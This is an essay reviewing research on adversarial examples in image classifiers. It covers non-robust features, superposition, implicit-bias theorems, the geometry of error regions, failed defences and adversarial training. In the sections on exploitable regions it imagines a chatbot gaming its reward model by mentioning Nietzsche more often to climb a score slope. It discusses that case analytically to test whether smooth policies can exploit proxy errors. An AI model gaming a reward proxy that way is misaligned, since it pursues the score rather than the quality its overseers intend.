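A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can alter it with a change too small for people to notice. Suppose photographs of cats tend to contain a faint texture. A classifier that uses it will be right more often, but an attacker can add the texture to a photograph of a dog without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over textures.

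The main experiment for this account works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. Take each training image, say of a dog, and choose a wrong label for it, say "cat".
3. Alter the image slightly until the classifier outputs "cat".
4. Put the altered image, which still looks like a dog, into a new training set with the label "cat".
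5. Train a second network from scratch on the new set alone.
6. Test the second network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The new training set looks completely mislabelled to a person. Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels either at random or by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
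|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible content would label every dog a cat and get almost every image wrong. The second network scored 43.7% because the alterations contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

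The version with random labels is weaker evidence because the alterations can also carry faint traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that these traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The version with the fixed rule guards against this because its visible features point to the wrong answer.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images that contained mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attack. Standard training on these images made an ordinary network substantially more robust. In a later exchange with critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the team pointed out that neither SGD nor any particular network design can therefore be the sole cause of vulnerability, because it also depends on the training data.

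It is less clear what the non-robust features look like. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the data set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

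A network can respond to fine textures and still have spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions first. Spectral bias concerns how quickly the output changes as the pixel values change, whereas the fineness of a texture is how quickly the pixel values change across the image. Suppose that the weights $w$ form a fine checkerboard. The score $w\cdot x$ then detects a pattern that changes rapidly across the image, but it is still a linear function of the pixel values.

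### Bugs and crowded features

Some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) trained one CIFAR-10 network as a target and ten more from different random starting weights. He searched for changes to images that made the target choose a wrong label while the other ten still chose the right one. In one test, these changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Changes from a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

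Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule. When the training images were made with the standard attack, the second network got 23.7% of ordinary photographs right. When they were made with his attack, it got 2.5% right, far below guessing, because it had learned the visible content with the wrong labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues replied to Nakkiran that they had never claimed bugs don't exist, only that fixing them would not be enough. His results support this, since both kinds of example occur in the same networks and which kind an attacker finds depends on the search.

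Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for the cause inside the network. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions. In a space with $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. If few features are present in any one image, a network can give each feature its own direction and tolerate the overlap. When feature $i$ is active with strength $a_i$, feature $j$ receives a false signal of

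$$a_i\,\langle f_i,f_j\rangle,$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the two directions. On ordinary images these signals are small, and the network can cancel them with a fixed threshold. An attacker can instead activate a great many features slightly. Suppose that 1,000 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05. Activating each one by 0.02 adds only 0.001 to "cat", but together they add 1. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear account, applied to internal features instead of pixels.

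Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 internal values and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs. When they trained the networks on attacked inputs to make them more robust, superposition fell.

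The evidence from ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, is weaker. Nobody knows how to set its level of superposition directly, so Gorton and Lewis compared versions that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the classifier's internal values from a few features at a time. It rebuilt the more robust versions' values more accurately, which suggests that those versions contain less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the classifier's last stage from 126 to 351. Both findings fit the account, but neither shows that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 robust, or how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

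### When training prefers the vulnerable network

Many networks can fit the same data, and some of them may be robust. Theorists have asked which one gradient training chooses. Much of this work concerns two-layer ReLU networks and gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems describe what happens once such a network classifies its training data well enough and training continues. The loss must be a standard one for classification, either the exponential or the logistic loss. The direction of the parameter vector $\theta$ then approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

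$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i,$$

where $N_\theta$ is the network. Roughly speaking, training looks for the smallest weights that still classify every example with a fixed margin, although it may not find the true minimum. Fast oscillations need large weights, so this looks like a preference for smoothness.

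*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which a network with smaller weights is less robust. Take $d$ inputs, each of length $\sqrt d$ and each pointing along its own axis, and label half of them $+1$ and half $-1$. One network has a unit for each input, with thresholds that make the unit output zero on all the others. Flipping this network's answer requires changing the input by at least $\sqrt d/2$. A second network has smaller weights and no thresholds. It gives the same answers on these inputs, but every unit is close to switching on, so a small change to the input can switch on half of them at once. A change of length $2\sqrt2$ flips its answer. With $d=10{,}000$, each input has length 100, and the first network withstands any change shorter than 50, while a change of length 2.83 can flip the second network's answer.

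Their theorem extends this to every network that satisfies the conditions above, whatever its width. It assumes that the inputs have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular to one another, that there are fewer inputs than dimensions, and that each label has a reasonable share of the inputs. The same small change, added to examples with one label and subtracted from examples with the other, then flips the answer on every training example, although a network exists that would withstand changes on the order of $\sqrt d$. The theorem covers only the training examples. In experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, more than the theorem allows, a single change still flipped at least 92% of them, and varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

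Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed some of these limits. They assumed that the data form $k$ round clusters whose centres are far apart and nearly perpendicular, that each cluster has a single label, and that the training set is somewhat larger than the number of clusters but not enormous. They proved that gradient flow then produces a network that classifies new examples accurately, whatever its width, but that one small change flips its answer on almost all of them. If the number of clusters grows roughly like $\sqrt d$, the change needed to flip the answer grows only like $d^{1/4}$, whereas a network exists that withstands changes growing like $\sqrt d$.

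The robust network uses one unit for each cluster, so near an example it reacts only to changes in that cluster's direction. The trained network adds up evidence from all $k$ directions, as a linear classifier would, so an attacker can shift the input along all of them at once. Even copying the label of the nearest training example would be far more robust than the trained network when the clusters are tight. In this setting, the bias that makes the trained network accurate on new data also makes it vulnerable.

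Whether training finds a robust network can also depend on the activation function and on how long training runs. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) describes a proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust networks on clustered data if a polynomial version of ReLU replaces the ordinary one. But a result about gradient flow describes where training ends up after unlimited time. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a network of two ReLU units with fixed output weights and two training points, at $-1$ and $+1$. Ordinary gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the most robust boundary, halfway between the points. But for almost every starting position that already classifies both points correctly with a low enough loss, the remaining gap shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the gap therefore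 means squaring the number of steps, so halving the gap left after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps, and halving it again takes about a trillion. They expect larger networks to be no faster, but they have proved this rate only for their two-unit network.

### Networks close to their random starting weights

The linear account can be proved for networks in lazy training, where a very wide network fits its data while the weights of each unit barely move from their random starting values. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) proved that for two-layer ReLU networks of this kind, with inputs of length 1, the score is typically around 1 in size, its slope is around $\sqrt d$, and the slope hardly changes over a distance of around $1/\sqrt d$. A single gradient step of that length is therefore likely to reverse the score's sign. This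 holds for every network close enough to its starting weights, even one trained on adversarial examples.

The theorem requires a network of width $m$ with

$$d^{2.4}\le m\le C\exp(d^{0.24})$$

for some constant $C$. If $C$ is 1, no width satisfies both conditions until $d$ reaches about 3 million, so the theorem mainly describes inputs of very high dimension. Experiments by Wang and colleagues found the same $1/\sqrt d$ scaling in trained networks. They also found that robustness improved as they let the weights move further from their starting values, which practical networks often do.

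Image classifiers are usually convolutional, so they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that convolutional ReLU networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and almost any width have adversarial examples. The proof doesn't provide a way to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that one gradient step is enough to find one, with probability at least 95%. The step's length is about $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length, which is essentially the smallest possible. This second result requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from one layer to the next, and smooth units instead of ReLU.

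The proof that random networks have adversarial examples relies on the network's slope staying almost constant around the input, so that a step downhill lowers the score steadily. These networks have adversarial examples because they bend so little near the input. But a random network has not learned anything, so these theorems cannot show how much of a trained network's vulnerability comes from its starting weights and how much from what it learned.

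### The cost of fitting noisy labels

Some networks become steeper because of their training data. Nakkiran made a set of images that were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $+1$. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. It had learned the simple rule first, as work on spectral bias would predict, and lost its robustness while fitting the wrong labels.

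Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a general law about this cost in 2021. If a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples with $d$ input values each, its Lipschitz constant must be at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The law assumes that the inputs have a length of about 1 and spread out in many dimensions, roughly like points on a sphere. The labels must contain randomness, the network must fit them more closely than the true pattern does, and its parameters must not be extremely large. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

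The law comes from a counting argument. In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is close to its average almost everywhere, and the chance that it takes a clearly different value at a random point is about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that a given function matches the random part of $n$ labels is therefore about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ clearly different functions. For one of them to fit, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

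CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. For a network with 10 million parameters, the law gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{50{,}000\times3{,}072}{10{,}000{,}000}}\approx 4.$$

Lowering this bound to 1 would take about 154 million parameters, or 3,072 per training image. A network with one parameter per training image would have a bound of about 55. This is consistent with Khromov and Singh's finding that, among networks large enough to fit their data exactly, wider ones are less steep.

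But a lower bound of 4 still allows a network to be fairly robust. If a network with a Lipschitz constant of 4 outputs 1 for some image, an attacker must change the image by at least a quarter of its length to bring the output to zero. Ilyas and colleagues fooled their CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of about 2% of an image's length. Unless the missing constants are large, such networks are far more fragile than the law implies they must be, and fitting noisy labels can explain only part of their vulnerability.

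For very large models, the law means that size removes one obstacle to robustness, but training may still not find a robust network. In the setting of Frei and colleagues, it fails to do so at any width. The law also concerns only the steepest slope anywhere, so it gives no information about how many inputs are near a steep place. And it doesn't apply to a model that never fits the noise in its labels, so it may put no lower limit on the steepness of a language model that sees most of its training text only once.

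### Which sense of smoothness the evidence refutes

Adversarial examples refute the claim that a trained network's output changes little under every small change to its input. The argument from smoothness depends on this claim, which describes smoothness in the local Lipschitz sense, measured against the margin between labels. Adversarial examples do not refute the claim that training favours slowly varying functions, or that trained networks are stable under random noise. A linear score varies slowly and is stable under random noise, but it is still easy to attack. Branwen's "extreme doubt" about any claim that networks are smooth is therefore too broad.

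A stronger bias toward simple functions would help where a network becomes steep by fitting wrong labels, as with Nakkiran's black and white squares, but not where the simple network is the vulnerable one. In the example from Vardi and colleagues, smaller weights made the network easier to fool. Trained image classifiers probably have both problems, since researchers have found useful non-robust features and plain bugs in them.

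## Whether exploitable regions are narrow

The argument from smoothness assumes that the dangerous exploits of a proxy are narrow, extreme optima. Most measurements in image classifiers suggest instead that the errors near an ordinary image belong to large regions whose edges pass close to it. Adversarial examples can still seem narrow, because random noise almost never produces one and a slightly different change to the image often fails.

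### Spikes, slopes and plateaus

An error in a score can have at least three shapes. A spike is an error where the score is badly wrong at one point but roughly right a short distance away. A slope is an error that grows steadily along some direction. A plateau is a wide area where the score is uniformly wrong.

The philosophy student's reward model could have any of these. It would have a spike if one meaningless string of characters got an enormous score, a slope if each extra mention of Nietzsche raised the score a little, and a plateau if every reply containing his name got the same high score, however bad the rest of it was.

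People often fail to distinguish how wide a region of error is, how near it lies to ordinary inputs, and how often a random sample lands in it. For example, *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that the "adversarial volume" must be very small, because otherwise adding random noise to an image a few times would find an adversarial example. This is a good argument that noise rarely lands in the region, but the region could still be very wide.

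A flat boundary shows how this can happen. Suppose it cuts the space of images in two, and the network is wrong about everything on the far side. The region of error then has no limit to its width. Let random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value carry an image across the boundary with probability $\mu$, which is less than one half. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, point out that the distance from the image to the nearest error is then

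$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $\mu$. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 1% of the noisy images cross, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, noise of this strength typically moves the image by 5.54, more than 20 times as far. If we weaken the noise until it typically moves the image by only 0.23, the chance of crossing falls below 1 in $10^{600}$. As with any linear score, random steps that small essentially never succeed, even though the region is infinitely wide.

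Ford and colleagues compared this formula with real classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they measured how much noise gave a 1% error rate and then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction for a flat boundary. For one ImageNet photograph, 0.1% of the noisy versions were labeled "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. In a two-dimensional slice through the photograph, the error from the noise and the error from the attack lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. Some other slices looked more complicated. An attack that could choose any wrong label found an error only 0.024 from the same photograph.

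### Rare errors close to every point

Errors can be extremely rare and still lie close to nearly every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained a ReLU network on 50 million points to tell the spheres apart. The network made no mistakes on 20 million new points. But when they searched along the surface of the inner sphere from random points, they found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

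They also proved a theorem about how close such errors must be. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Of all the error regions that cover a given share of the surface, the one that stays furthest from typical points is a cap, the piece that a single flat cut removes. But even a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. If a classifier is right on a share $p$ of an $n$-dimensional sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is therefore at most about

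$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}.$$

For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the bound is about 0.10. It holds for any classifier, whether its errors form one compact cap or many scattered pockets, so we can't infer how wide the error regions are from how near they are.

A simpler network in the same study had a boundary with no spikes. The boundary was an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2=1$, where $z$ is a rotated version of the input. To classify every point correctly, all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ must lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, most of them lay outside this range, yet the network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. The errors in the coefficients average out at a random point, but an attacker can move along the axes where they are worst. When the network started with correct coefficients, further training lowered its average loss but soon produced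 adversarial examples.

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and the theorem leaves much of their vulnerability unexplained. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified only 0.7%, yet its errors lay at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than its accuracy required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the mechanism probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

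### Many directions lead to an error

Researchers have measured the width of error regions more directly by counting the perpendicular directions in which an attack succeeds. A narrow spike would allow few of them, while a flat boundary allows many. If the boundary is at a distance $t$ and the attacker can move the input by $\varepsilon$, the number of perpendicular moves that reach it is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon^2}{t^2}\right\rfloor,$$

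up to the number of input dimensions. An attacker who can move ten times the minimum distance therefore has 100 perpendicular directions to choose from.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues used this result to search for such directions in networks trained on MNIST. With changes of length 5, they found an average of 44 per image in a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. Random changes of the same length within the space these directions span fooled the network 99% of the time. About 25 of the directions also fooled a second network. A convolutional network had about 15, of which only two also fooled another network. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports more than 50 perpendicular directions for 30% of the images tested on a standard ImageNet classifier.

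*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) mapped the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, the researchers looked for the smallest change that altered the label, then the smallest such change perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly across successive directions. For an ordinary network, even the change in the fiftieth direction was hard to see. The boundary was usually close between these directions too, but sometimes much further away. Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the idea that adversarial examples are isolated or come from sharp protrusions of the boundary.

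Their evidence against narrow spikes is good but covers only part of the space. Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available, and the researchers searched for those in which the boundary was closest. They also had to leave out directions in which the pixel values went out of range before the label changed. For the ordinary network, these made up as much as 60% of the directions sampled.

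*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes attacks that could change only a random selection of an image's pixel values. When the selection was small, attacks were difficult even with large changes. A slope would behave this way, since with a linear score, an attacker who can alter only half of the values must typically change each one twice as much.

Another way to test width is to add noise to an adversarial image and see whether the network still gets it wrong. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, found that moving the images completely out of the region of error took noise considerably stronger than the original alteration, especially on ImageNet. But correctly classified images were much more stable under the same noise.

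*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) gives the best evidence that some of these regions are narrow. Roth and colleagues found that adding noise to an attacked image tends to move its scores back towards the true label, and used this to detect 99% of standard attacks on CIFAR-10 with a false alarm rate below 1%. The scores must therefore bend around many attacked images, because noise would push linear scores equally often in either direction. Roth and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples lie in a cone surrounded by the true class. This may be compatible with the other findings, because an attack designed to make a small change tends to stop just inside the region, which may be narrow there and widen further in.

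### How much of image space a class takes up

These studies all start from ordinary images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead tried to measure the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For class $c$ and images with $D$ pixel values between 0 and 1, the set is

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\},$$

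where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to the class. They call it the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample it, they began with an image of pure random noise, repeatedly adjusted the pixels in the direction that raised the probability of the class, and stopped when it passed 90%. They did this up to a million times and measured how the resulting images varied.

Their main measure is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions account for most of the variation. The covariance matrix of the samples has eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$, which give the variance along $D$ perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

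$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio equals $k$. If one direction has a variance of 9 and nine others each have a variance of 1, the ratio is only $18^2/90=3.6$, because the first direction has half of the total variance.

| Images | Pixel values | Samples from a standard network's class region | Natural images of a class |
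|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

The ImageNet experiments used a threshold of 80% instead of 90%. A second measure of dimension, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The set of images it matched to a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

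They concluded that a network's class regions fill nearly all of image space, so every image is close to every class, which would explain adversarial examples. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions had higher robust accuracy, the share of test images they still classified correctly under strong attacks. Even in the most robust networks, the class regions had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of natural images. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, people could recognize a horse, a dog and a deer in samples from the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140. Samples from a network with 60% robust accuracy also included a recognizable dog and horse, but those from networks at 43% and 0% were unrecognizable.

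To link dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues modelled a class region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position among images with $D$ values. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and the second covers the remaining distance to its edge. In a simulation with $D=3{,}072$ and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Two random images have an average squared distance of 512.

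The formula also shows that a region must be large, as well as high-dimensional, to be close to a random image. A ball of radius 1 that spans all 3,072 dimensions is still at a squared distance of about 468 from a random image, hardly nearer than another random image would be.

### What the dimension measures

The high figures for standard networks may come mostly from the noise that the sampling starts with. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so its true participation ratio is the full number of pixel values. The measured value is slightly lower because the number of samples is limited. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a formula for this bias. When the data include every pixel value of $N$ sampled images, it becomes

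$$\frac{1}{d_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac1N+\frac{1}{d_{\text{true}}}.$$

With a million samples, pure noise would therefore give about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues report almost exactly these figures for standard networks. The samples from those networks also looked like white noise and had barely moved from their starting points, which suggests the same explanation.

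If each sample barely moves, the samples cannot show whether the region fills the space. Suppose the "cat" region consisted only of tiny separate pockets, one close to every possible image. The search would move each noise image slightly, into the nearest pocket. The samples would still look like noise, and the participation ratio would again be close to 3,072. But every part of this region would be narrow, and the whole region could take up a negligible share of the space. The nearest-neighbour measure has the same weakness, because tiny movements hardly affect the distances between random images.

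A low participation ratio is also hard to interpret. Every class region that contains any images has all 3,072 dimensions, because if a network's confidence is above 90% for one image, it is also above 90% for every image close enough to it. The ratio only describes how the samples are spread, and a single direction in which they vary a lot can dominate it. Suppose we vary the overall brightness of random-noise images, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the ratio falls from 3,072 to about 35, although the images still vary as much as before in every other direction.

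The comparison with natural images is uneven too. The photographs in a data set are only a small sample of what people would accept as a picture of a cat. If we change every pixel of a cat photograph slightly and independently, people still see a cat, so the set of images they accept also extends in all 3,072 directions. People can also say that a picture of noise shows nothing, whereas most classifiers must choose one of their labels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that the decision regions divide the whole space of images, so with $m$ labels each region covers $1/m$ of the space on average. For CIFAR-10 this is a tenth of all possible images, although the network need not be 90% confident about them.

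The study gives good evidence that, in a standard network, almost any noise image is close to a confident region for any chosen class. Searches that began with natural images needed slightly smaller changes. In the most robust networks, the samples moved a squared distance of about 600, which is more than the average between two random images. These networks' lower ratios therefore can't simply come from the starting noise, but they may partly reflect where gradient ascent tends to end up.

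### Flat regions where the network is wrong

*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) measured how sharply the loss curved at each step of an attack that repeatedly followed the gradient. The experiments used several network designs and images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The curvature first rose, peaked where the predicted label changed, and then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong label. The paper calls the flat area beyond the boundary the "Uncanny Valley".

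Their measure of curvature concerns the weights of the network's last layer, not the pixels. For a single image it is

$$\kappa=\lVert w\rVert^2\Bigl(\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i\phi_i^2\Bigr),$$

where $w$ is the last layer's weights, $\phi$ is the internal values that enter that layer, and $\hat y_j$ is the probability of label $j$. The middle factor shrinks automatically as the network becomes confident. With two labels at 50% each, it is 0.5. If one of them rises to 99.9%, it is 0.002, which is 250 times smaller. The fall in curvature therefore mostly shows that the network is confident in its wrong answer, and does not directly measure how far the region extends.

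The loss can also keep rising where its curvature is low. Once a network is confidently wrong, its loss is approximately the raw score of the wrong label minus that of the right one. This difference can grow linearly, and in the attacks the loss did keep rising while the curvature fell. The same error can therefore be a slope when measured in raw scores and a plateau when measured in probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%.

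In another experiment, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by a constant. This scales all the raw scores equally, so every image keeps its label. But with a large constant, the loss stayed almost level around an ordinary image and then rose sharply at a certain distance. So the scale of the scores partly determines how abrupt an error looks. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) found that the average loss followed similar paths during attacks on small networks trained on pictures of clothing, even when their robust accuracy was quite different. The shape of the path is therefore not a reliable measure of a network's robustness.

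### What "sharp" has to mean in the argument

In the third step of the argument from smoothness, "sharp" could mean that exploits are narrow, that random sampling rarely hits them, or that a small change to the input can reach them. Adversarial examples in image classifiers are usually rare under random sampling and a small change away from ordinary images. The evidence that they are narrow is much weaker, and most measurements around ordinary images suggest that they are not.

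The argument works only if exploits are narrow. A smooth policy would struggle to exploit a narrow spike in the score, because it would have to produce one exact answer while giving quite different answers in very similar situations. But it can climb a gradual slope by shifting all its answers a little in the same direction. For example, the philosophy chatbot could mention Nietzsche slightly more often in every reply and get a slightly higher score each time. Averaging the score over nearby answers flattens a spike but hardly changes a slope, so a training process too coarse to detect the spike could still follow the slope.

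A plateau gives less guidance from a distance, since the score may not rise until an answer reaches the edge. But a wide plateau is easy to hit by accident, and once a few of the chatbot's replies land on it, training will make similar replies more common.

These measurements come from image classifiers, where an attacker can change each pixel by a tiny amount. A chatbot's reward model scores text, which can only change by whole tokens, and its score may jump between two similar replies. Some of its errors may be real spikes, but the argument needs evidence that the dangerous errors are usually spikes.

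## How far the vulnerability has persisted in image classifiers and language models

Researchers have tried to rid image classifiers of adversarial examples since Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013. On the main public leaderboard, the most robust network still gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong, even though the test uses tiny photographs in only ten classes. It is hard to give a comparable figure for language models because there is no agreed way to decide when two texts are close.

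### Defences that failed

Many proposed defences have failed. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many of them, told alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress.

Anyone who can compute gradients to train a network can also compute them to attack it, so testing a defence should be easy. But researchers often tested their own defences with attacks that failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, then broke those defences. Carlini gave the example of a defence presented that year at a leading computer security conference. The network classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under the paper's own attack, accuracy on a sample of images rose to 100%, so the attack was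 apparently moving the images in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, makes such mistakes harder. It tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lists a lower figure if anyone finds a stronger attack. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench*, it accepts only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimization while classifying, because other defences often just make gradient-based attacks harder.

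Four defences on the leaderboard, all from 2019 and 2020, classify between 89% and 94% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly but at most 1.35% of attacked ones. AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. One network from 2021 had a robust accuracy of 71.28% against AutoAttack and 64.20% against a stronger attack. Any robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower.

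### Training on attacked images

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images instead of ordinary ones. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2017. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small on images $x$ with labels $y$. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

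$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in S}L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad S=\{\delta:\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes that alter no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon$ is usually 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Starting from a small random change, they repeat the step

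$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{proj}_S\bigl(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathrm{proj}_S$ trims any pixel change that has grown larger than $\varepsilon$. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ from a zero change is the fast gradient sign method. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps with $\alpha=2/255$. After the ten steps, the network takes one ordinary training step on the altered images, and the attack begins again on the next batch. Each round of training costs about nine times as much as usual.

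Adversarial training requires a network to give the right label everywhere within a small distance of each training image. This is in effect the local smoothness that the argument from smoothness assumes. If ordinary gradient training already produced it, adversarial training would be unnecessary.

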